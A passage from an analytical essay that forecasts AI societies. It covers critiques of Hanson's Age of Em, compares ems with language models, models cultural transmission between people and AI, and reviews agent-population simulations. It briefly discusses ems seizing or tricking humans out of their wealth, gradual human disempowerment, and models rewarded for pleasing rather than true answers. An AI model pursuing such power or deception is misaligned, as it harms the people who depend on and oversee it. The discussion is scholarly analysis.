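Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review at Econlib (2016). He thinks zoning rules, shortages of natural resources and any task that ems do badly would slow growth drastically. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry, which obstacles delayed until people overcame them. He added that the first city or nation to overcome such obstacles in an em economy might quickly dominate the world.

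Caplan answered in Bet On It's *The Age of Em* that for the world economy to double every month, people would have to overcome one bottleneck after another, ever faster. He thought one in a million was a generous probability for this, even if ems exist. He later wrote in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the world economy will never double even annually, whatever happens with AI.

Caplan is right that the required growth quickly becomes enormous. Twelve monthly doublings multiply the economy by about 4,000, and 24 multiply it by almost 17 million. A commenter on Hanson's reply calculated that industry growing at this rate could surround the sun with solar collectors in about two years. So monthly doubling could only be a short phase, which fits Hanson's view that the age of em would last a year or two. But Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate seems far too confident, since he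 also has no data on economies that can manufacture workers. The factory times are best treated as a limit on how fast the economy could grow, and the actual rate is unknown.

Caplan's other main objection is that employers would choose to copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* relays his reasoning that most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't see ems as human. In his view, ems would start out as slaves, and their owners would decide which brains to copy.

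Hanson accepts that ems might be more submissive than people today and work longer hours. But he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He thinks the best guide to ems is the most productive people alive today, who aren't robot-like and don't work under threat of pain. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and produced a bomb quickly.

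Alexander similarly worries that employers would drug or alter ems until they could think about nothing but work. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that breaks and wandering thoughts help people notice problems and opportunities, so removing them would make workers less productive. This is convincing for jobs that need judgement, but Hanson expects many ems to do hour-long tasks that somebody else has already defined, and his answer is less convincing for those.

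Caplan also uses Hanson's speeds to question whether retired humans would be safe. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, and ems live through millennia in one human year, he puts the risk at about 40% a year. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed and 30 years per generation, there would be about 33, and the risk would be 15%, which is still alarming. Hanson responds that he offered humans only a reasonable hope. When Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, suggested that clever ems would trick humans out of their money, Hanson pointed out in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth throughout history.

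More generally, Baum objects that other authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topics. He finds some of Hanson's extrapolations strained, such as the claim about em cities, which Hanson supports with an article on Amazon's data centres. He also suspects that Hanson wrote his own hopes into the scenario, for example by giving ems prediction markets, which have long interested Hanson. Hanson replies that urban economics supports the claim about cities, and that a more competitive world should adopt more efficient institutions as well as better machines.

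These answers address Baum's examples but not his general point, which the debate itself supports. Hanson, Caplan and Alexander all start from copied human brains in a competitive economy. Hanson derives a society of hard-working people with recognisably human lives, Caplan a society of slaves, and Alexander a society of drugged workers who may not be conscious in any way that matters. A better test would be to give the premise to ten social scientists separately and publish only the conclusions that most of them reach.

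### Long chains of likely steps

Another worry is that a long argument can be unlikely even when every step looks good. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35%. With steps at 80% it is 11%. Sandberg connects this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a detailed story more believable than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely.

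The steps are rarely independent. If all ten depend on the same underlying fact, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 90%. If they tend to fail separately, that chance could be as low as zero. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones were right. Ten such estimates of 90% multiply to 35%, whether or not the steps are independent.

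In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that the book makes hundreds of specific forecasts. If just 66 independent forecasts each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is below one in a thousand. This fits the low probability Hanson gives his exact scenario.

But most of the conclusions don't depend on each other. Temporary copies could exist without dense cities, and monthly doubling could happen without either. Suppose ten conclusions each follow from the premise by a separate step with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is still 35%, but given the premise we should expect nine of them to be right. If each conclusion instead failed whenever an earlier one did, we should expect only about six to be right. A conclusion can also have several arguments behind it, as monthly doubling does, so it may hold even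 if one of them fails.

Some assumptions do support many conclusions at once, and the docility of ems is a good test case. In a second Econlib post, Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong if ems are docile slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan took them from three of the book's six sections, picked out 23 claims, and lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the claims, for reasons such as Caplan having misread them, and found that Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19. Six of the 12 disputes came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like.

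So this one assumption accounts for about a third of the claims in the sample. Hanson scored the audit himself and the sample is tiny, but it suggests that the scenario's claims follow from a few shared assumptions. The probability of those assumptions matters more than the number of steps. The premise that ems come first matters most, because every conclusion depends on it.

### Replacing ems with language models

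Ems and trained language models are both software that operators can copy, save and delete. But Hanson starts by assuming that nobody can improve on the original brain (Fourmilab, 2016), so ems keep human memory, emotions and quirks, apart from a few small tweaks he allows. Developers, by contrast, shape a language model's habits through training and can change them with more training. The table shows what happens to Hanson's main results.

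| Result for ems | For language models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a few originals do most of the work | Survives | Training is expensive and copying is cheap |
| Most copies are short-lived | Survives | Long sessions cost more to run |
| Workers need breaks, leisure and retirement | Fails | Models don't tire or age |
| Workers crowd into a few dense cities | Fails at current speeds | Network delays are short compared with the time models take to write |
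| Speeds reach about 1,000 times human | Undetermined | Depends on future chips and model sizes |
| Clans become social and political units | Undetermined | Copies may not care about each other, and companies own them |
| The economy doubles about monthly | Undetermined | Models can't yet do every job |
| Humans retire on their investments | Undetermined | Depends on who owns the models and which jobs remain |

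Hanson's prediction of short-lived copies still holds for language models, though for a different reason. A language model doesn't get tired, but its stored vectors make long sessions expensive, so it often costs less to start a new instance with a short summary of the work so far. An instance can also leave its successor written notes, which pass on much more than a fresh copy of a tired em could remember. Temporary copies can therefore split even jobs that last for weeks.

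Of the results that rest on physics, the one about cities fails most clearly. A model that writes 45 tokens a second takes 22 milliseconds per token, so a 40-millisecond round trip across the United States takes about as long as writing two tokens. Operators can therefore put most of their data centres wherever power and cooling are cheap. That could change if models ran much faster, but the fastest setting in the 2027 hardware forecast described earlier was only about 100 times human pace. The chips that run a single model still have to be close together, so data centres will be hot and dense wherever they are.

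Sandberg thinks the argument for faster growth holds for AI as well as for ems, because either would let investors turn capital almost directly into labour. That seems right, but the argument doesn't show how much faster growth would be. An em could by definition do almost any job the person it was copied from could, including the jobs that would otherwise become bottlenecks. Language models have uneven skills, so the tasks they do worst could hold up growth. The 3.4-fold annual growth in inference capacity doesn't establish how fast the whole economy could grow, because a small industry can grow this fast by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

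Caplan's docility objection is much stronger for language models than for ems. An employer of ems would have to find a brilliant person who was also perfectly obedient, whereas developers can train a model to follow instructions. Hanson's main defence is that the most productive people aren't robot-like, which is weak evidence about software that was never a person.

His results about values also lose most of their support. He argues that growing wealth has moved people from the values of farmers towards those of foragers, so he expects ems living near subsistence to move back towards farmers' values. Language models don't live at subsistence in any comparable sense. They learn from human writing and imitate some human habits, so research on people may predict some of their behaviour. But each prediction needs testing on models first.

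Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* (2021) draws on Hanson's work and also starts from software versions of people, but its conclusions are fewer and broader. Karnofsky expects digital people to speed up economic growth and to make social science much easier, because researchers could run the same person through many different situations. He also worries that whoever controls a virtual world could make its rules permanent. Since he says little about the details of work or family life, less of his argument depends on human psychology, and more of it applies to language models. Researchers can already do the kind of experiment he describes with a language model, by running it thousands of times from the same starting state and changing only its instructions.

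## Working out how culture would be passed on

Hanson's method predicts particular customs, such as how ems would work and retire, but of all its results, these apply least well to language models. A forecaster can instead study how customs spread without predicting which ones will arise. For example, when a country uses a single national textbook, as in the first section, any error in it reaches every child.

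The concepts used here come from research on cultural evolution. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define culture as information that individuals acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. Culture changes through three processes. Variation is the presence of different traits, such as words, recipes or opening moves in a game. Transmission passes a trait from one individual to another. Selection makes some traits more common because individuals are more likely to adopt them. They use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines generate or mediate, and they argue that AI is changing all three processes at once.

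Cultural evolution resembles biological evolution only loosely. A child gets genes only from its parents, but people can pick up a cultural trait from anyone, as *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) points out. One widely used chatbot can therefore influence millions of people directly.

### What AI changes

AI can add variants that people would hardly ever produce. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it estimated the chance of a human playing one of its moves at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo probably learned such moves by playing against itself, and its successor played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Language models mostly learn to reproduce what people have written, so their novelty comes mainly from combining ideas that no single person knows all of. They can also produce huge amounts of text with little variety.

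Copying becomes more accurate, at least between machines. A story that keeps 95% of its details at each retelling keeps about 60% after ten retellings, while an operator can copy a model's weights ten times in a row and lose nothing. But users see a model's answers rather than its weights, and the model writes each answer anew. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, compare this to oral tradition rather than print. Change can also be sudden, because when a developer replaces a model, every instance gets the new habits on the same day, whereas a new habit spreads gradually among people.

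Companies increasingly set the rules that determine which parts of culture spread. Recommender systems, which choose what appears in people's feeds, usually favour whatever keeps users engaged, including posts full of moral outrage. Developers reward models for answers that human raters like, which can favour a pleasing story over a true one. Customers then choose between models on price and usefulness, so a model's quirks can spread because the model is cheap.

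A cultural trend doesn't prove that selection caused it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of songs that become simpler with each generation of singers. Audiences may prefer simple songs, or singers may simplify what they can't remember, which would not be selection. AI could also produce a trend without selection if models edit everyone's writing in the same direction.

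### A two-population model

A very simple model shows how much depends on who learns from whom. Suppose a fraction p of people and a fraction q of AI systems have some trait, such as using a particular word. In each period, people move a fraction α of the way towards the AI systems, and the AI systems move a fraction β of the way towards people:

p(t+1) = p(t) + α × (q(t) − p(t))

q(t+1) = q(t) + β × (p(t) − q(t))

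If α and β are small, the gap between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 − α − β each period, so the two eventually meet. The quantity βp + αq stays the same throughout, because the first equation adds αβ(q − p) to it and the second subtracts the same amount. The meeting point is therefore

(βp + αq) ÷ (α + β)

where p and q are the starting values.

Suppose 20% of people and 80% of AI systems have the trait at the start, and α is 0.02. If β is 0.1, both end at 30%. If β is only 0.001, both end at 77%:

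| Periods | People (β = 0.1) | AI systems (β = 0.1) | People (β = 0.001) | AI systems (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 27% | 44% | 31% | 79% |
| 50 | 30% | 30% | 57% | 78% |
| End | 30% | 30% | 77% | 77% |

People learn from AI systems at the same rate in both cases. The outcomes differ because the AI systems also learn from people in one case but hardly do in the other. After ten periods, people's answers would differ by only four percentage points between the two cases, while the AI systems would differ by 35 points. So forecasters could get an earlier warning by tracking what models write than by surveying people.

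The number of AI systems doesn't appear in the equations, so a trillion instances would affect the outcome only if they made people learn more from AI, which would raise α. The end point depends only on the ratio of α to β, so doubling both would lead to the same end point sooner.

A developer can change the end point by retraining. Suppose that in the second case, after 50 periods, a developer releases a new model that cuts q from 78% to 10%. People are at 57% at that point, but they and the AI systems will now end at 12%.

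The model treats people as one group and AI systems as another, keeps α and β constant, and does not let either group invent something new or prefer one trait for its own sake. It also assumes that traits spread only by imitation. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) shows that a culture can also form and persist when individuals all alter what they receive in the same direction. An AI copy editor that replaces unusual words with common ones would have this effect whoever wrote the text.

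### How much people learn from AI

The best evidence on α for language comes from Yakura and colleagues. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted, because a speaker in an unscripted conversation can't paste in a chatbot's words. To find which words ChatGPT favours, they had it edit texts that people had written before its release. They then estimated how often people would have used each favoured word without ChatGPT by combining data on words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose frequency had changed in a similar way before the release.

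In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than the estimated level without ChatGPT. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. But "delve" later fell below its estimated level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample across all categories. By then people had started to mock it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

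The same researchers ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each player. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

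The experiment gives a direct estimate of α for a single session. The chatbot either always used a word (q = 1) or never did (q = 0), so the difference between the two outcomes equals α, which Yakura and colleagues estimate at 0.36. That is 18 times the value in the table above. But the players had just seen the same few words repeatedly, and much of the effect could disappear within a day. The "delve" reversal also suggests that people can move away from an AI habit once they recognise it as artificial, which would make α negative.

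People might keep something useful for longer than the word "delve", which has no practical advantage over "explore". In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,155 people. Players earned points by choosing ten moves through a network, and the best routes began with losses, which people tend to avoid. Each of the 30 groups had five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first eight players were machines trained on 1,000 networks. Each later player saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

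Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, people were still using it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had learned directly from a machine. It died out in the other six. About 87% of learners chose the player with the highest score, so the strategy spread mainly because its advantage was visible. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, some people imitated the better AI strategy, but later players failed to take it up, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

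These results support forecasts that people will adopt useful AI methods whose success they can easily check. They are much weaker evidence about politics or religion, where nobody sees a score.

### How much AI learns from people

β is harder to estimate. AI systems learn from people through training text, raters' judgments and developers' decisions, and only the first is partly open to outside measurement. Many developers train models on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. As more of those pages come from AI systems, new models learn more from older models and less from people.

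Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) published the newest measurement of AI text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, ran AI-text detectors on them and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

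The AI text is unevenly spread. It appeared on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites (a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive) and 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and hobbyists. A developer who gave more weight to central and institutional sites could therefore train on much less AI text than a random sample contains.

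Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive but only English pages. It found strong signs of AI writing on about 10% of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), less than a third of the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for English-only pages. Pew reports the share of pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for false alarms and missed AI text, and exclude pages with very little text. A gap this large suggests that forecasters should treat any single figure with caution.

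Studies of new pages give higher numbers. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the firm Graphite estimates that about half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated, and that this share was flat for the five quarters up to early 2026. Graphite suspects the share stopped rising because such articles do badly in search results, which would be selection against AI text.

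The share of all web pages that contain AI text can keep rising even while the share of new articles that contain it stays flat. Suppose AI text is on 24% of existing pages and 50% of new ones, and new pages replace a fifth of the web each year. The overall share would rise to about 29% after one year and keep rising towards 50%.

Training on AI text can make models less varied. A phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If each model learned only from such a sample of its predecessor's output, the phrase would soon disappear and could never return. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer phrases. Models also tend to favour the more common option. If each generation squared the odds between two equally good phrasings, a 60–40 split would become 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4.

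Researchers call the result model collapse. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say human text may prevent collapse. In the example above, adding new human writing would bring back lost phrases. But Yakura and colleagues doubt that human language can still serve as an independent anchor, because it now changes in response to AI. This matches the two-population model, where a high β pulls AI systems towards people who have already moved towards AI.

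### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare partly because competing ideas and customs have so far needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A good recipe spreads because it benefits those who cook it, while a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This limits how harmful a culture can become, though they admit the limit is far from perfect.

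If AI systems can create, pass on and choose between cultural products, a custom could spread without benefiting anyone. Selection would start to favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and reproduce. It could also happen much faster, because AI systems could test enormous numbers of messages on people before societies learned to resist the harmful ones.

An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, models from other companies could then take on the same personality. A trait can therefore pass between lineages through public text, but developers can intervene, and they now usually train their models to avoid this personality.

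Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but has little influence on the wider world. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the surrounding culture or benefit from it, and may become a resource that others use in cultural conflicts.

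In the two-population model, this concern corresponds to a β near zero and AI systems that also change one another. Suppose β is zero and the AI systems' own interactions raise q by half a percentage point each period. With α at 0.02, the share of people with the trait eventually trails q by 25 percentage points but rises just as fast. It would keep rising until nearly everyone had the trait, even if the trait did them no good.

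*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, when a war, an economic crisis or a ban could stop the process halfway. This is a fair objection to treating such scenarios as forecasts, but it doesn't show that the mechanism they describe is wrong.

Another objection, which extends the domestication argument to culture, is that people still guide culture deliberately through schools, moderation and criticism. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but reply that people will have to give up a lot to avoid AI once most entertainment and conversation run through it.

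People may also value human work because a human did it. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that cars didn't end interest in running, and that a sympathetic message may mean less to people who learn that a machine wrote it. The decline of "delve" and the apparent failure of AI articles in search results are consistent with this preference, though both could have other explanations.

The argument also seems to overstate how much the old limit protects people. Communities with harmful customs can take generations to fail, so over a decade or two, people rely much more on being able to reject what hurts them. They can do so as long as they have alternatives and enough money to choose between them.

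The cultural argument therefore depends heavily on an economic one. AI systems need chips and electricity, and as long as people pay for these, an AI culture that people dislike will struggle to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people's money won't last, because they expect AI systems to take over most labour and many spending decisions. Anyone who rejects that economic forecast has good reason to doubt the more extreme cultural outcomes too.

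Machines are already a growing audience. Osmonbekov cites a security firm's finding that web traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. About a quarter of developers now design their software interfaces mainly for agents. These agents mostly do tasks for people, so the figures aren't yet evidence of a culture that machines make for each other. A better indicator would be the share of texts that AI systems write, pass on and act on without any person reading them or having asked for the result.

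### One culture or many

Most controlled studies find that AI assistance makes people's work more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model tuned on human feedback. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) reports that essays by different people were less diverse when they wrote with the tuned model. It also describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. An analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

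Each person can gain from using AI while the group loses variety. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study of scientists in which AI use was associated with three to five times the output and citations for individuals, but a narrower range of topics overall. Given those individual gains, each scientist has little reason to stop using AI.

AI may also weaken differences between cultures. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites research showing that AI assistance pulls prose towards Western norms. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in academic abstracts. The traces were weaker in recent abstracts, and much weaker still after a single model rewrote them. The paper calls this second result an upper bound because real authors use AI selectively.

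The evidence is less clear for the web as a whole. A study by Dolezal and colleagues of text from mid-2022 to mid-2025 found no statistically significant fall in stylistic diversity or factual accuracy as AI text became more common, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026). The results may differ from those of lab experiments because the experiments usually give everyone the same task and assistant, while people on the web write about different things with different tools. The study could also have missed a small effect, or an effect could have appeared since it ended.

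AI may encourage new subcultures, partly because it can adapt cheaply to small groups. A community of a few hundred people could have stories, songs and lessons in its own dialect, and people have already used language models to help revive endangered languages. AI can also prompt human invention. Professional Go players had improved little for decades, but they improved sharply after AlphaGo, and some of their new moves resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's. Groups might also develop slang because chatbots don't use it. AI agents may form their own norms as well, which the next section examines.

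*Machine culture* also considers a harmful kind of variety, which it compares to the Tower of Babel. If everyone's assistant confirmed what its user already believed, people could lose the shared understanding of the world that they need to argue productively.

A two-group version of the model helps separate these possibilities. Suppose 10% of one community and 50% of another have a trait, and α is 0.02. If both use the same AI system, the 40-point difference between them halves about every 34 periods and eventually vanishes, whatever β is. If each community instead has its own AI system, and both systems start at 80%, the outcome depends on β. When β is 0.1, each system learns readily from its own community, and the communities end at 22% and 55%, which preserves most of the difference. When β is 0.001, they end at 77% and 79%.

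A choice of many assistants doesn't guarantee many cultures. If companies adapt a few models from the same lineages for each community but rarely update them on what its members say, the communities will still converge. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) similarly cautions that training models to give more varied answers may produce only superficial variety if it doesn't come from the kinds of experience that make people's language differ.

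For routine writing such as emails, reports and application essays, homogenisation is the better-supported forecast, because several experiments point to it and people have little reason to make such writing distinctive. Subcultures seem more likely where people care about belonging, such as in music, humour and religion, but so far the case for them rests mostly on what AI makes possible. A forecaster should predict diversity within communities separately from diversity between them, because members of a community could become more alike even as communities grow further apart.

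## Using simulations and real agent populations as evidence

An example in the previous section assumed that AI systems change one another's habits by half a percentage point each period. Nobody has measured that rate. Researchers can look for this influence by letting agents interact in a simulation, or by watching agents on a real site such as Moltbook. A simulation also lets them rerun history with one condition changed, which demographers can't do with countries.

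### Stand-ins for people, or agents for their own sake

Some simulations use AI agents as stand-ins for people. Lee and colleagues describe one by Piao and co-authors in which 10,000 agents reproduced patterns such as political polarisation. Other simulations study the agents themselves, because agents will increasingly interact with each other. If simulated agents split into hostile camps, that is direct evidence about AI populations, but it is evidence about people only if the agents react as people do.

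The procedure is nearly the same for both uses:

1. Choose the models and write each agent's instructions.
2. Decide what agents remember, whom they meet, what they can do and what resources they have.
3. Run the simulation many times, because chance alone can change the outcome.
4. Change one condition, keep everything else the same, and run it again.
5. Compare the results with data that the models didn't learn from and that nobody used to build the simulation. A simulation of people needs human data, such as a survey taken after the model's training ended. A study of AI populations needs records of real agents at work.

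Step 3 is easy to neglect. If something happens in all of five runs, its true frequency could still be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). If it happened in all of forty runs, that lower limit would rise to 93%.

### Conventions and committed minorities

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five plays, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a group.

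Populations of agents running three of the four models tested settled on a single letter within 15 rounds, while those running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents converged at a similar speed. This isn't very surprising, since a mathematical model in which agents follow a few fixed rules converges in much the same way.

More surprisingly, some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first play, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The imbalance appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time.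 By the third play, the share choosing M had reached 56%, so agents met and matched on M more often, until everyone used it.

A developer who tested one instance alone would therefore find no preference, even though a population of these instances has a clear one. Forecasters can't learn a lineage's habits just by questioning a single copy.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also took populations that already agreed on a letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other letter. In Llama 3 populations, as few as one committed agent out of 48 (2%) could overturn the convention. In Llama 2 populations, it could take 16 out of 24 (67%). Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of the two letters with no committed agents at all. The Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory than the Llama 2 agents and a population twice the size, so the range isn't purely a difference between models.

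Experiments with people found that activists had to make up about 25% of a group to change its custom. Someone who used these agents to predict that threshold could have answered 2% or 67%, depending on the model. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't use their agents as proxies for people, and these results suggest that nobody should without checking against human data.

### Were the agents reciting?

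Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been repeating material from their training data. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code has agents keep only the last word they matched on, which makes later matches more likely.

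Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models misunderstood their situation. Asked five times each, all the models they tested answered that they were playing against one partner. The models recommended sticking with the first letter that matched, but agents following that advice would not have reached general agreement, because different pairs match on different letters first. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention, or why different models favour different letters.

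The reply is convincing about the minorities and the favoured letters. Convergence alone remains weak evidence, because simple rule-followers converge too.

The objection weakens simulations of people much more than it weakens studies of real agent populations. An agent that recites published research on humans adds nothing to that research. But real agents were trained on the same research, so if they recite it, that is part of how AI populations behave. The remaining risk is that they recite it only when a situation looks like a textbook example, and act differently at work. Flint Ashery and colleagues suspect that recall of published work spoils experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. In their informal tests, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

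### When culture accumulates

The naming game has no generations, so it can't show whether agents build on what earlier agents learned. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents decided how much to give each other, and the most successful passed their strategies on to new agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations and GPT-4o agents didn't. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Both models are now old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it was early evidence that findings from one model may not apply to AI agents in general.

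*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a harsher world. It starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, who must find food and can give or steal energy, have offspring and leave written notes for others to read or change. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, so only its notes and offspring can outlast it. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

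| Version | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can't see each other's notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents whose instructions encouraged creativity wrote the most, but they neglected food and reproduction. Their populations lasted barely longer than one lifespan, so hardly any agents were left to inherit what they wrote. The basic version lasted about 17 lifespans. In one of its runs, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed master plan.

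The populations that couldn't read notes, and so couldn't share a written culture, lasted longest in this experiment, though their agents helped each other less and were more aggressive. Among the populations with a longer memory, those with more food died out sooner, although five runs of each version are too few to be sure.

The evidence for accumulation is also limited because it relies on Claude models to label the agents' behaviour and work out which notes descended from which. The family tree of ideas is therefore partly one AI system's interpretation of another's writing. In addition, all the agents ran on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The clearest lesson may be that instructions matter, since encouraging creativity cut the populations' survival time to about a fifteenth. To apply such results, a forecaster has to guess what instructions real operators will write.

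### Markets and inequality

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIvilization v0*, describe a much larger world, which opened to the public in late August 2025 and has had tens of thousands of agents. The agents study, apply for jobs, make goods and trade them. Human users can set an agent's long-term goals or give it direct orders, so the population isn't fully autonomous.

Each good has a pool containing some units of the good and some coins. The price is the number of coins divided by the number of units, and every trade keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 units and 10,000 coins, so the price is 100. If an agent buys 10 units, 90 remain, and the pool must hold about 11,111 coins to keep the product at 1,000,000. The agent therefore pays about 1,111 coins, and the price rises to about 123.

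As in real financial markets, extreme price changes in the 23 goods studied were far more common than a bell curve would predict, and large changes tended to follow each other. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign of realism, but a burst of large purchases from such a pool would produce big price changes whoever was buying. Running the same market with traders who act at random would show how much of the pattern comes from the language models.

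The results on inequality need similar care. Among 11,856 employed characters, wealth and education had a rank correlation of 0.65, and the median chief executive was about 300 times as rich as the median cleaner. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this link through platform rules that reserve the best jobs for the most educated characters. They didn't fix in advance which characters would rise or how prices would move from their starting values. The price of apples rose 184-fold while the price of wood halved.

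The same project shows how much agents' results depend on the software around the model. In a controlled test with 80 agents per version, agents with the full planning software averaged an education score of 20.9 while also making goods and staying healthy. Agents that could plan along only one line at a time averaged 6.4. A forecast based only on how good the models are would miss this difference.

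### Smarter agents and scarce resources

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only some of them, such as a few charging points shared by seven electric cars. Each agent runs a tiny language model, with 124 to 410 million parameters, that predicts demand from recent rounds. When the resource can serve fewer than about half of the agents, populations with different models and the ability to learn overload it more often than the simplest population. When it can serve more than about half, the same populations hardly ever overload it.

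The title is misleading, because no population in the main experiment has more capable models than another. The more "sophisticated" populations add a mix of models, trial-and-error learning, and the ability to form groups. The simplest population flips coins, and it has a hidden advantage because the coins' odds are set to match the resource's capacity, which the other agents don't know. When the resource has room for one agent, coins with odds of one in seven would overload it in about 26% of rounds, while the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5%.

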